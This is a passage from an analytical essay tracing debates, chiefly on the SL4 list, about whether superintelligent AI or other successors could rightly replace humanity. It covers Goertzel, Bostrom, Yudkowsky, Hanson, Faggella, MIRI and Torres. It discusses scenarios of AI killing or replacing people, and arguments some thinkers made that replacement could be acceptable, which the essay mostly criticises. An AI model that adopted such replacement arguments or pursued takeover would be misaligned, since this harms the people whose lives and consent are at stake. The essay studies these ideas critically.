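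He also explains how he used to answer the objection that no one can derive an "ought" from pure logic, because each "ought" has to come from another one. He thought the same reasoning would prove that nothing exists, since each cause needs an earlier cause. Something does exist, so he concluded that morality must have a starting point too, probably one that humans could not conceive of. He suspected that it involved consciousness and new physics. But we can see that the world exists, while the dispute was about whether there is a morality that binds every mind.

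These essays are less reliable about what other people had told Yudkowsky. He writes that his younger self "did not even think to explicitly note" the assumption about the word "right". That may be true, but Bostrom had pointed it out to him in December 1998. Bostrom said that a mind could recognise good without being moved by it, and that the meaning of "good" probably had something to do with human concerns. Yudkowsky quoted both remarks and argued against them.

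Similarly, Yudkowsky writes in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that one day in 2000 it simply occurred to him that people might prefer to live even if life is meaningless. By then Hughes, Fabulich, Bostrom and den Otter had all told him that they wanted to survive, and Fabulich had even worked out why this would be a good reason not to help him. Yudkowsky was apparently more willing to consider the point when it concerned Atkins, to whom he felt he owed honesty.

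He also recalls treating all progress towards superintelligence as "a pure good without a hint of danger". In the posts, he gives people an even chance of being treated well by the Powers and prepares himself for everyone to die. His recollection is compatible with the posts because he saw the danger to people but believed that if they died, it would be for something that mattered. In 2002 he discovered that his machine would have killed them without achieving anything that mattered.

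Yudkowsky writes in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he can't bear to read his old work, that people who were there have already corrected him once, and that he is unsure of the order of events. His posts are therefore better evidence of what he believed at the time, while the essays are better evidence of what eventually persuaded him.

Yudkowsky's mistake about motivation does not by itself refute the 1998 conclusion. Suppose programmers took half of Bostrom's advice and gave a machine a strong desire to do whatever was right, but no special concern for human survival. Someone could still argue that people should build this machine and accept its verdict, even if it concluded that humanity should end. One can reject that argument by refusing martyrdom, as Bostrom did, or by denying that "right" refers to something wholly independent of what people care about.

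Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal takes the latter course. It does not rule out replacement, since people who knew more might conceivably choose to make way for something else, but the machine would have to base the decision on human wishes. This is much better than deferring to whatever the machine discovers, though what people would want if they were wiser is not the same as what they have agreed to. In April 2001 Yudkowsky had supposed that if superintelligences were right to break us up for atoms, we would agree once we understood the issues, and kill ourselves. A machine could similarly tell a woman who did not want to die that a wiser version of herself would have consented. Bostrom's democratic clause would at least have given her a vote, though it had problems of its own.

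## What a successor would need for its existence to be good

People who knew more might choose to let machines replace them, but they would first have to know which machines deserved to. Neither kinship nor intelligence is enough to decide that. From 2004, members of SL4 and people close to the list proposed other conditions, including joy, growth, freedom of choice, consciousness and values much like ours. We can see what each condition contributes by imagining a successor that meets only that one.

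### Joy, growth and choice

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) wanted a standard that would apply to minds quite unlike ours but still rule something out. He used "transcension", a word borrowed from a Damien Broderick novel, to mean any technological change, fast or slow, that fundamentally alters life and mind.

Goertzel began with happiness. If nothing else counts, the best universe may be a single unchanging wave of pleasure, with no thoughts, individuals or events. He called this the problem of the "universal orgasm". A pseudonymous SL4 member, Metaqualia, apparently favoured something like it, but Goertzel did not. It is hard to call such a universe bad, since it contains a great deal of pleasure and no pain, but without individuals it is also hard to say who would be enjoying it.

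Goertzel therefore added growth, which he defined as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. Growth is no better by itself, because a program that forever wrote longer and more complex programs would satisfy the definition even if nobody used or enjoyed them.

Joy and growth together rule out both of these futures, but Goertzel saw that these two values don't protect people. Humans are much less happy than they might be, and he thought they were "basically begging to be transcended". A machine that cared only about joy and growth could painlessly kill unhappy or unproductive people and replace them with better minds.

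Goertzel's remedy was to add choice, and he called the result Voluntary Joyous Growth. He thought sentient beings should be free to choose their own destiny, including unhappiness or stagnation. Choice isn't enough by itself either. Goertzel imagined every mind in the universe retreating into a private video game, where nobody's choices conflict with anyone else's and they could all choose to be miserable and learn nothing forever.

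If these values conflict with human survival, Goertzel's answer is to weigh them. Even if superhuman AIs worked out that our matter and energy would produce more joy and growth in some other form, they would have to take account of people's wish to stay. But he did not make that wish decisive. Where two beings want incompatible things, he would side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall. Some invented scores show how little protection this gives:

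| Use of the Earth | Joy | Growth | Choice | Total | Total if choice counts 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People keep it | 5 | 2 | 10 | 17 | 207 |
| Machines take it | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| More capable machines take it | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Counting choice twenty times is just enough to save people from the first machines, but not from the more capable ones. Any fixed weight has the same defect, because a sufficiently joyful and productive successor can always outscore people. The zeros also favor people, since the machines would make choices of their own. Goertzel considered a version that ranks choice first and turns to joy and growth only when choices conflict. But a dispute over who gets the Earth is a conflict of choices, so this version would not reliably protect people either. People would need a rule against killing them without their consent, however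 much good killing them would do.

Goertzel wrote that a legacy of voluntary joyous growth was "a lot more important than whether or not the human race as such continues". He described a "Tao of Speciecide", in which a species recognises that its time has come and ends itself gracefully, as Nietzsche thought a mature person should choose a good death. He admitted he was being deliberately outrageous. He had a strong personal bias towards humanity's survival and said he would never act against his own species.

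His speciecide is voluntary, which makes it much less alarming than the deaths Yudkowsky had been prepared to accept in 1998. But only individuals can consent, and some would refuse. Goertzel's practical plan had the same problem. He rejected lying to the public about the risks or launching a transcension against most people's will, and hoped to persuade a majority that the risk was worth taking. A majority could accept that risk for itself, but its right to accept it for everyone else is much less clear.

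### How SL4 members answered Goertzel

Goertzel had tried out parts of the essay on SL4 and in private email, and he included several of the responses in it. Philip Sutton, who read an earlier version, pointed out that it omitted the preservation of what already exists, which was very important to him. Goertzel called this value "Nostalgia" and said it didn't matter much to him. He thought growth and preservation could both be satisfied unless the universe filled up, in which case he would choose growth. "Nostalgia" is an odd name for a value that includes a father's wish that his children go on living, though it suits Goertzel's attachment to his Jimi Hendrix CDs.

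Rafal Smigrodzki suggested a more abstract principle on the list: "Find rules that will be accepted." Goertzel thought this came close to his own, because only minds with wills can accept a rule. But a machine could satisfy this principle by killing everyone who rejected its rules. Goertzel's expanded version partly closes this loophole by requiring the machine to create or maintain a community of minds that can accept rules. However, "create or maintain" still allows the machine to replace one community with a more agreeable one.

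Another member, Jef Allbright, said that growth fits the universe because the universe grows. Goertzel developed this into an argument against Yudkowsky's Friendly AI. He preferred principles that matched the universe's "attractors", meaning patterns that many systems fall into from many starting points. He thought that preserving humanity no matter what went against one such pattern, that the old gives way to the new. His argument has the same weakness as effective accelerationism, because a tendency can be universal without being good, and we still prosecute people who kill the old even though the old give way to the young everywhere.

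Goertzel also had an engineering reason for giving an AI abstract values. He suspected that an AI that kept rewriting itself would lose a specific rule such as "Don't kill humans" but might keep a general one about joy, growth and choice. He presented this as a hunch for experiments to test. If he was right, the general rule might survive partly because so many things would count as following it, and the AI could keep the word "joy" through many revisions while changing what it applied the word to.

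Yudkowsky told Goertzel that an early draft did not do his own theory justice. He wanted AI to preserve the *humane* parts of human nature, such as compassion, humour, curiosity and the wish to be better, but not tribalism. Goertzel was unsure he had understood this position, which he called Humane AI, but he objected that most people would include belief in God among the things they wish for themselves, and he did not want machines to inherit it. If the standard is what wiser people would wish, someone has to decide what counts as wiser. This is a fair objection to any plan that relies on idealised human wishes, including the one Yudkowsky published that May.

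By October, another member, Michael Wilson, was using Goertzel's name as shorthand for recklessness. Wilson thought that impatience to build something and see what happened did not excuse endangering billions of lives. He was criticizing Goertzel's methods more than his values, and the criticism was a little unfair, since Goertzel wanted to experiment on limited systems before deciding whether to go further, and was willing to consider a stable AI guardian if the results were frightening. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) kept the three values, with "freedom" in place of "choice", but conceded that no method was likely to guarantee that advanced AI would be friendly.

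### Minds that feel nothing

Joy requires someone who can feel it, and Bostrom had worried since 2001 that evolution might eliminate such beings. In the autumn of 2004 he told SL4 that he had finished an essay on the subject, *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004). In it he argued that competition could keep producing complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about.

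He described two ways this could happen. In one, uploaded people replace parts of their own minds with standard modules that do the job better, until none of these people is conscious. In the other, minds give up love, jokes, art and friendship because these take time away from work. Bostrom called minds that still value such things "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing.

A small disadvantage would be enough. Suppose the two kinds of mind start in equal numbers and the purely efficient ones multiply 1% faster each year. After *t* years, the eudaemonic minds' share of the population is:

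1 / (1 + 1.01*ᵗ*)

The share of minds that feel joy falls to 27% after a century and to about one in 21,000 after a thousand years, even if nobody attacks them. Bostrom concluded that under some conditions the only remedy would be a worldwide policy that changed which minds prospered, for example by taxing the joyless ones and subsidising the rest. A country that tried this alone would fall behind its competitors.

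In the SL4 thread about the essay, Jeff Medina doubted that a mind would gain anything by losing its feelings. He argued that blind people have no competitive advantage over sighted people, and that if pain interferes with someone's thinking, the fault lies in how the mind responds to pain. Wilson disagreed because he thought human subjectivity was a tangle of evolved biases and blind spots, so a mind built from scratch to reason correctly would always be more efficient. It comforted him that people could improve themselves enormously, perhaps indefinitely, without giving up subjectivity, although they would never quite catch up with such a mind.

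Medina's comparison is weak, because blind people have lost information and a machine without feelings need not lose any. But Wilson assumed that a mind can reason efficiently without felt experience, which nobody knew then or knows now. If every mind able to examine its own thoughts is conscious, as Medina thought possible, Bostrom's first scenario can't happen.

Sebastian Hagen, another member, was attracted to the future Bostrom feared. He said becoming an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind might be one of the first things he did after uploading. He wanted to use more intelligence to find out what had objective moral relevance. Like Yudkowsky in 1998, he ignored the possibility that nothing did. Hagen also asked why humour, love, sport and the other activities on Bostrom's list were relevant to the value of human life.

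Wilson replied by asking what else human life consisted of. He thought Hagen was cheerfully volunteering to become a machine that wants only paperclips. He also said that if people had dealt with the problem of competition, being less efficient would only mean that things took longer, and asked, "what's the hurry?" He was right to ask, because efficiency is valuable for getting us more of something we want, and Hagen proposed to give up almost everything people want to look for something that might not exist.

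Hagen's better question was what right we have to call a society worthless when we can't understand it. Suppose its members build beautiful cities, but none of them has ever felt anything. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody could ever see either. Someone who agrees with Moore can find some value in these cities, but it is the value of a landscape, and few people would give up their lives, or anyone else's, to improve a landscape that nobody will visit. We could be badly wrong about whether the society's members feel anything, which is a reason to be careful before destroying such a society and before making way for one.

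Wilson and Medina also disagreed about what would happen to morality. Medina asked whether you would lose your moral sensibilities if you could no longer see or hear. Wilson answered that empathy "no longer works" in a person without felt experience. Given enough computing power, he said, such a person could still predict what others would do by simulating them, but would have lost the link between their feelings and his own.

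He was right about empathy in the sense of feeling with somebody. A nurse who has never felt pain can't wince with her patients, but she may still learn exactly when they need morphine, and she won't necessarily neglect them. Concern for others can be a goal without being a feeling, so a machine that felt nothing might still look after people very well. But its work would be worthwhile because of the people in its care, and if it replaced them, it would have nobody left to look after.

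A successor would need more than consciousness, because a fully conscious civilisation could be in constant agony, which would be worse than having no consciousness at all. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom, 2014) returns to this problem by considering an economy in which copied human minds do all the work. Bostrom warned against judging these workers' lives by imagining how we would feel in their place, never seeing our families again. Their owners could adjust their moods directly, so they might feel cheerful absorption, mild anxiety or not much at all, depending on which made them most productive.

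### Everything except boredom

Yudkowsky thought any short list of requirements, such as joy, growth, choice and consciousness, would leave out something essential. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argued that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless the minds that shaped it inherited human values in detail.

His best-known example is a mind that has every human value except boredom. It searches for the best possible experience until more searching is unlikely to be worth the effort, then fills the universe with endless repetitions of the one it has found. The mind may be conscious, kind and delighted throughout.

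Suppose, for illustration, that this mind has enough resources for a trillion experiences. It can repeat one that is worth 100, or have a trillion different ones worth 10 each. If repetition takes nothing away, the repeated experience wins:

- one experience repeated: 10¹² × 100 = 10¹⁴
- different experiences: 10¹² × 10 = 10¹³

Now suppose that each repetition is worth half as much as the one before, as it might be to somebody who gets bored. The different experiences are still worth 10¹³, but the repeated one is worth:

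100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200

That is one fifty-billionth of the alternative. The two minds agree about every single experience, but the future one likes best is almost worthless to the other. Yudkowsky called value fragile because of cases like this, in which leaving out one component ruins nearly everything, though he did not think every omission would be so disastrous.

He also imagined a mind that wants the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend but doesn't care whether it really has. It would sit alone forever, feeling like a great scientist and a loyal friend. Many people would reject that life even if they never got bored.

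Yudkowsky disliked the idea of endless pleasure even when he was still willing to let humanity die. *Dreams of Transcendence*, an Extropians post from September 1999, quotes him as saying that he wouldn't mind a few thousand years of physical pleasure, but that it "would get boring eventually".

How much value repetition removes depends on who has the experiences. If one woman watches the same sunset a trillion times and remembers every one, halving the value each time may be generous. But if a trillion women each see it once, none of them is bored, and it seems wrong to say that the second woman's pleasure is worth half as much because another woman already had it. We don't value a baby's laugh less because other babies have laughed. A universe full of people having the same wonderful day would be much poorer than it might have been, and a terrible exchange for our own. But it would not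 be worthless, so Yudkowsky's conclusion is too strong when the repeated experiences belong to different people.

Another objection is that any capable machine will have a kind of boredom, because repeating the same thing is a poor way to achieve most goals. In the discussion under *Complex value systems are required to realize*, one participant says he tries to have only this practical kind of boredom, and that the claim that creatures like him would make a worthless future is baseless. He argues that a machine that wanted to spread through the galaxy would keep meeting new problems.

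He is probably right that it would not soon settle into dull routine. But boredom that serves a practical purpose lasts only as long as there is something useful left to learn. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will explore metallurgy with great ingenuity, then stop when it has found the best method. People, by contrast, keep going to new places on holiday even when they already know one they like.

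Yudkowsky's argument allows for a nonhuman successor, as long as it shares certain values. It can have any body, live at any speed, and enjoy things we could never understand. He was happy to imagine a galaxy full of such beings, and he thought that if aliens had independently evolved sympathy, boredom and consciousness, we might want to be their friends. A reader of the essay suggested that evolved aliens would have to share something with us, because evolution works only on creatures that can die, and these must learn to protect what is fragile in themselves.

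Almost any successor would fail because many values have to be present at once. Suppose a future would be nearly worthless if it lacked any one of ten values, and a mind with arbitrary goals has a one-in-ten chance of having each. If the chances are independent, only one such mind in ten billion has all ten.

Goertzel objected to that way of counting because engineers don't pick goals at random. In a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) suggested that an AI might absorb complex human values by living and working with us, without anyone having to write them down.

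This changes the odds a great deal. If teaching gives a machine a 90% chance of acquiring each of the ten components, it has a 35% chance of acquiring them all. The chance may be higher, because a machine that learns sympathy from people probably learns some of the other components along with it. But 35% is still alarmingly low for an irreversible decision, and a machine that seems to have learned all ten may only have learned to talk about them. Goertzel's objection is therefore a good reason to hope that a machine could share our values, but it doesn't yet justify handing over the world to one.

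Goertzel had also suggested that good values might not have to come from people. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he discussed a machine whose goal is to rearrange every molecule in the universe into the shape of Mickey Mouse. He called the goal stupid, and thought a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with it if the system interacted freely with the universe and could revise its goals. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, thought such a machine would be unlikely to give up its goal. Goertzel replied that real minds may not be driven wholly by explicit goals and may therefore drift away from some of them, though he admitted he had no rigorous argument for this.

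Even if Goertzel was right, a machine could avoid stupid goals without having good ones. Conquering the galaxy is not obviously stupid, and many intelligent people have tried to conquer as much of the world as they could.

### Heirs whose values drift

Robin Hanson was less worried than Yudkowsky about keeping human values intact. In December 2008, while the two were debating the future of AI on their shared blog, Hanson contrasted their positions in a post called *Two Visions of Heritage*. He saw our inheritance as accumulated innovations in bodies, minds, habits and economies. Competition had mostly produced these innovations, and they carried values along with them. Farming had replaced hunting, and he expected uploaded minds to replace biological ones and new kinds of AI to follow. He expected values to keep changing, as they always had. Hanson thought our main task was to avoid disasters,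 so that our descendants could add to what we leave them.

This view is more generous than Yudkowsky's, and history supports it. A devout farmer from the year 1300 might be appalled to learn how few of his descendants go to church, but we don't think that makes the centuries since then a waste. If he had been able to stop everyone's values from ever changing, we would regard it as a catastrophe.

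In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky asked Hanson whether there was any change in values he would regard as a disaster. He also asked what good thing Hanson expected the future to contain even if almost nobody in it valued that thing for its own sake. He said that if there was no such thing, Hanson had described a universe empty of value, which we should take almost any risk to prevent.

The second question is difficult for Hanson. Competition might preserve knowledge, cooperation and some honesty, since these are useful to nearly everyone, but it is less clear that it would preserve affection or play. Yudkowsky's conclusion, however, depends on the change being nearly total. The descendants Hanson imagines would start with human minds and alter them piece by piece, so they might keep a good deal without meaning to.

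The farmer's descendants also changed their minds partly for reasons he could have understood. They met people of other faiths, read more, and listened to arguments about slavery and cruelty. Bostrom's joyless workers would win because they reproduced faster, regardless of the reasons for or against joy. Hanson could answer that many historical changes were of this kind too. Farmers displaced hunters because farming fed more people, and nobody proved that farmers had better values. That is true, but it hardly justifies letting it happen again with higher stakes. We can be content with what we inherited from the farmers and still not want descendants that feel nothing.

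A continuous line of descent does not help by itself either. Wilson had asked whether a path of small improvements might lead from him to a machine that wants only paperclips. Each version might approve of the next, and the last would have no reason to regret what it had lost. He raised this as a problem for Yudkowsky's plan to consult an idealised version of humanity, since the wiser version might have dropped something precious without mentioning it. Wilson wanted the AI running the process to act as a neutral party and watch for such losses. The problem is worse for Hanson, because competition has no such observer.

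SL4 members already disagreed about whether competition would continue at all. In January 2004 Perry Metzger had argued that limited resources and competing actors who can pass on their characteristics are enough for natural selection. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection also requires other conditions, including frequent deaths to free up resources. Metzger answered that many single-celled organisms have no fixed lifespan and still evolve. He also expected death to stay common, "especially when less prepared entities meet more prepared ones".

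Metzger was right that selection doesn't require old age. Bostrom's arithmetic doesn't require any deaths either, because a group can become a tiny minority while still growing. But a tiny minority may still live well. Hanson expected a few "ancients", people from our own time, to survive on the margins of the future. He thought their descendants would still enforce some property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that even a tiny share of the vast wealth would be plenty to live on. But if the rest of the universe felt nothing, almost all the value in it would lie in those few people.

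Yudkowsky's alternative was to have one AI with carefully chosen values prevent this kind of competition. Hanson disliked how much would then depend on a single team of programmers. If they were unwise, nobody could correct them. That danger is as real as the danger of drift, and the farmer would have been an unwise programmer of this kind if he had been given the chance.

### The worthy successor

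Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and publishing company and interviews AI researchers on a podcast, wants people to build an AI that meets a list of this kind. He calls it a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He cares most that it is conscious and that it keeps expanding what living things can do and become.

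Faggella's standard improves on de Garis's because a machine that only calculated quickly would not meet it. It also rules out the silent cities and the unchanging wave of pleasure. But the two qualities leave out kindness. An empire of conscious minds that constantly invented new powers, and enjoyed using them to torment weaker creatures, would have both. Faggella could reply that such an empire is not morally valuable and so not worthy, but he would then have to add other qualities to his list, and Yudkowsky's examples suggest he would need many.

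Nobody has a reliable test for the first quality either. A system trained on human writing can describe grief or delight fluently whether or not it feels anything. If we judged wrongly, we might hand over the future to something with no inner life, and nobody would be left to notice the mistake.

The word "you" in Faggella's description also obscures the problem of consent. One person may gladly let the successor decide the future, but her approval can't give it authority over a neighbour who wants to see his grandchildren grow up.

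If we add kindness to the list, the case for replacement weakens. A superintelligence could keep humans alive with a small fraction of its resources, as Bostrom had argued in 1998, so a successor that cared about others would have little reason to get rid of people who wanted to stay.

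## How rejecting human replacement became a premise of AI safety

AI alignment is the work of making sure that an AI has the goals its makers intend. As a way of protecting the future, it is worth doing only if it matters which goals the AI ends up with. Someone who would welcome any superintelligence as humanity's successor has little reason to care, because they would accept one that turned the galaxy into paperclips as readily as one that filled it with music. They might still want their chatbot to follow instructions, but they would not consider it a catastrophe if a superintelligence with unintended goals replaced humanity.

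Suppose that safety research raises the chance that the first superintelligence has the intended goals by an amount *d*. Let A be the value of the future if it has them, U the value of the future if it has others, and K the harm it then does by killing people. Leaving aside its cost, the research is worth:

*d* × (A − U + K)

For illustration, let *d* be 10% and A be 100.

| What happens if the machine has other goals | U | K | Value of the research |
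|---|---|---|---|
| It kills everyone and makes paperclips | 0 | 1 | 10.1 |
| It kills everyone and creates a future as good as ours would have been | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| People die out by choice and it creates a future as good as ours would have been | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 1 for killing everyone is arbitrary, and someone who thinks such killing is wrong whatever it achieves would refuse to put it on this scale. But the research is worthless only if the machine's future is as good as ours and nobody is harmed in bringing it about.

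People may believe that U equals A because they think whatever replaces us is fine, or because they are confident that every superintelligence will arrive at good goals by itself. Yudkowsky held the second view in 1998. It is a belief about how minds work, and he later gave it up. Accepting that a superintelligence might be bad doesn't settle whether it would be acceptable for a good one to replace us, and people in AI safety still disagree about that.

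### The Singularity Institute's change of purpose

The Singularity Institute, the oldest organisation in the field, did not initially reject human replacement. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed creating the institute to fund the building of a seed AI, by 2005 if possible and by 2010 at the latest. It defined success as the existence of at least one superhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step. Failure was any event that sterilised the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System, since no one would then be left to create a Singularity.

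An AI that killed everybody would not have been a failure by this definition, because the AI would be intelligent life. But Yudkowsky added that most of his readers probably wanted to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible, so a war that killed billions "would probably count as at least a partial failure". He expected critics to accuse the group of plotting the end of humanity "regardless of whether or not we admit to it".

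The Institute opened in July 2000 with the aim of building a superintelligence as fast as possible. Within months it began work on Friendly AI, which kept the aim of building a superintelligence but required that it be designed to benefit people. After Yudkowsky decided that he was not ready to write the program, the Institute concentrated on researching how a machine could have safe and stable goals. In 2013 it dropped "Singularity" from its name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. By 2024 its leaders thought that this research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they turned to persuading governments and the public to halt the development of superintelligence.

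### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom gave the field another of its foundations in 2002, when he defined an existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the subject, shows that researchers still use much the same wording.

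The definition does not mention human beings. A superintelligence built on Earth would itself be intelligent life originating on Earth, so if it killed every human, the first half of the definition would not apply. The second half would apply if the machine then wasted the potential by making paperclips for ever, which would make the outcome an existential catastrophe, but not if it created a magnificent civilisation and so fulfilled the potential, perhaps better than we could.

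This does not mean that Bostrom would have approved, because defining one kind of disaster does not imply that everything else is harmless. In 2005 he imagined someone instantly and painlessly killing all six billion people and replacing them with six billion very similar ones. The future would be about as good as before, but he thought we ought to resist the exchange strongly because it would mean the involuntary deaths of six billion people.

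Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford until it closed in 2024. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers on the influence of utilitarians in AI companies, says the institute's researchers sometimes used "x-risk" for threats to all intelligent life from Earth and "hx-risk" for threats specifically to humans. It treats the distinction as a way of playing down human extinction. That may be unfair, since people who didn't care about human extinction would have little need for a separate word for it. But the distinction does show that they saw the two as different problems.

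### Three premises

"AI must not replace humanity" can express at least three different premises:

1. Humans must survive.
2. Humans must decide what happens to them.
3. The future must contain what is valuable.

No one of them implies either of the others, as a few imaginary futures show.

| Future | Do humans survive? | Did humans decide? | Is it valuable? | Is it an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense? |
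|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paperclip maker kills everyone | No | No | No | Yes |
| Wise and happy machines kill everyone | No | No | Yes | No |
| Everyone chooses to have no children and leaves the world to wise and happy machines | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Machines keep people as drugged pets for ever | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| People vote to give up everything but bare subsistence, and can never reverse it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

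Bostrom's definition matches the third premise in every row. Most people outside the field probably start from the first premise, because they want their children to live.

Paul Christiano, who once led a team working on alignment at OpenAI, asked in 2018 when an *unaligned* AI might be morally valuable. He thought a universe full of AIs could be good either because they wanted what we want or because they flourished on their own terms, so that we could be happy for them even though they wanted something else. He worked mainly on the first possibility and thought the second was a plausible fallback, but he was very unsure which unaligned AIs would deserve our goodwill. Someone can hold this view and still believe that an AI flourishing on its own terms would have no right to take the Earth from us.

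In a series of essays in 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a difficulty for the second premise. Yudkowsky had argued that the future would be almost worthless unless values very close to human ones shaped it. Carlsmith asked how alike human values are. Two people who seem to agree today might want different things after a million years of improving their own minds, and Stalin's values were human values too. If a good future requires a near-perfect match, each of us has reason to fear other people's values as well as the machines'.

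Carlsmith's question counts against the argument that humans should decide because they will decide well. Another argument for letting them decide is that their own lives are at stake. On this view, people would be entitled to turn down a successor even if they were wrong about its merits, though the same principle would forbid one group of humans from choosing for everyone else.

Any one of the three premises is a reason to support alignment research. A mother may care only about the first, and a philosopher only about the third. People in the field were able to work together for two decades without agreeing on why humanity should not be replaced, because the outcome they feared most, replacement by a paperclip maker, violates all three. Their differences matter only if someone might build a machine that would be good for the universe but bad for us.

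### MIRI's answer to the charge of caring only about humans

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, deny that they are partial to their own species. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They also think humanity should build a superintelligence one day, and would regard a civilisation permanently locked into twenty-first-century values as dystopian.

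They object to building a superintelligence soon for two reasons. Wiping out humanity would be "a grotesque tragedy in its own right", whatever came afterwards, and they expect that what followed would also be bad. A superintelligence might not be conscious, and even a conscious one would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds. It would take the resources that other civilisations, human or alien, could have used. People who like the idea of many strange kinds of mind should therefore be especially unwilling to give power to one that doesn't value variety.

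Soares illustrates this with a parable about an engineer who expects no trouble because the AI's values will be complex. The AI burns every human for fuel, along with the children of alien species, and fills galaxy after galaxy with mechanical puppets. No two puppets say the same thing, so the shows are extremely complex, but nobody is watching them. The AI never had feelings, and it took itself apart long ago because that was the most efficient way to make more shows. The parable is effective against anyone who values complexity, intelligence or growth for its own sake, as some accelerationists do. It has no force against Christiano's fallback, which requires a successor that flourishes.

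Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that protecting people and caring about the far future do not really conflict, because holding back is best for both. In terms of the formula, they think U is close to zero and K is very large, so both favour caution. The conflict returns if this forecast is wrong. Suppose today's training methods gave a machine an even chance of becoming kind, curious and happy, but also an even chance of killing us. Someone who cared only about how much value the future contained might take that chance if delay carried its own dangers, but few parents would take it on behalf of their children.

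### Torres's criticism

The philosopher and historian Émile Torres argues that many people who warn about extinction would accept one kind of it. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out without leaving any successors. If the last human died tomorrow and intelligent machines carried on, the extinction would be terminal but not final. Torres thinks that many technologists and philosophers care only about avoiding final extinction, and calls them "pro-extinctionists".

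They can still say they oppose human extinction because they use "human" broadly. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), Torres explains that many futurists count any successors as part of humanity, even entirely artificial ones, though some require them to have a moral status comparable to ours. Two people could therefore sign the same statement against human extinction even if one wanted to preserve our species and the other wanted to replace it.

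Torres calls the broad usage of "humanity" a linguistic trick. Some people may use it that way, but the word causes trouble for everyone because, as the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns notes in *'Humanity'*, writers on extinction use it in many senses, without clear agreement on its meaning. The broad sense also has an honest purpose. If our descendants gradually change so much over a million years that biologists would give them another name, it would be odd to call this a catastrophe.

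Torres also separates *going* extinct, which can bring suffering and early death to people now alive, from *being* extinct, which means there will be no more people. This distinction helps explain why some philosophers care so much about whether humanity has a successor. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills 100%. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys all future value. If good machines carried on after the second war, most of that extra loss would disappear for anyone who counts the machines' lives as equal to ours, but the harm to the people killed would be the same.

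Yudkowsky is the most surprising name on Torres's list of pro-extinctionists. Torres quotes him, with an omission, as imagining superintelligences that care about each other, are aware of the world and have fun. Yudkowsky said that if the sacrifice of the whole human race would reliably produce such minds, and nothing else would, "I would ultimately make that trade-off."

That remark rests on several conditions, and Yudkowsky thinks none of them holds in practice. Nobody knows a reliable way to build such minds, and he thinks people who took their time might build them without sacrificing anyone. Accepting a sacrifice because there is no other way is not the same as favouring it. The philosopher Derek Shiller, who is also on the list, is a much clearer case. He argues that because resources are limited, we should have artificial children instead of natural ones and "engineer our extinction"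 once artificial creatures could live better lives than people on the same resources. Torres applies the same label to Shiller's recommendation and to Yudkowsky's answer to a hypothetical question.

Still, the remark Torres found is important because it shows that Yudkowsky, probably the best-known opponent of building superintelligence, does not treat human survival as an absolute requirement. It is also hard to reconcile with his own website, where he and Soares write that killing everyone who stands in the way of your vision of the future "sounds like supervillain behavior". They could reply that the supervillain is wrong to think there is no alternative, while the hypothetical case stipulates that there is none. But supervillains usually think they have no alternative. Even if Yudkowsky really had none, he would be sacrificing eight billion other people, not his own arm like the man in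 the rockfall.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not mention Torres on that page, but two of their points answer the accusation that they are indifferent to our species once its successors arrive. They regard the killing as a tragedy in itself, and they want humans or their descendants to live alongside new kinds of mind. These points leave open what they would do if they had to choose.

Torres's category is also very wide. It includes the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated at length when an interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, then said that it should survive. Thiel wants people to transform their bodies and become immortal, but told the interviewer that he would rather keep his body than become a computer program. If enough people transformed their bodies, our species might eventually end without anyone dying. Torres, by contrast, regards uploading as death, because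 two copies of a mind could exist at once. If both were the original person and one died, that person would be both alive and dead. This is a good reason to deny that both copies could be the original person, but it doesn't settle whether a single copy could be.

With some qualifications, Torres thinks extinction is bad because of the suffering and early deaths of the people alive when it happens, and so would see nothing bad in everyone freely choosing not to have children. Torres, like Yudkowsky, therefore accepts that humans need not exist forever. The two disagree about whether a wonderful successor could ever make up for killing humans.

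AI Frontiers makes a similar case against total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of happiness minus suffering across all beings. If AIs could be happier than people and use fewer resources, a total utilitarian should prefer to give them the resources. The commentary criticises a compromise proposed by Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which such AIs would receive 99.99% of everything and humans 0.01%, and compares the human share to life in a terrarium. But 0.01% of a galaxy of 100 billion stars is ten million stars, about one for every 800 people now alive.

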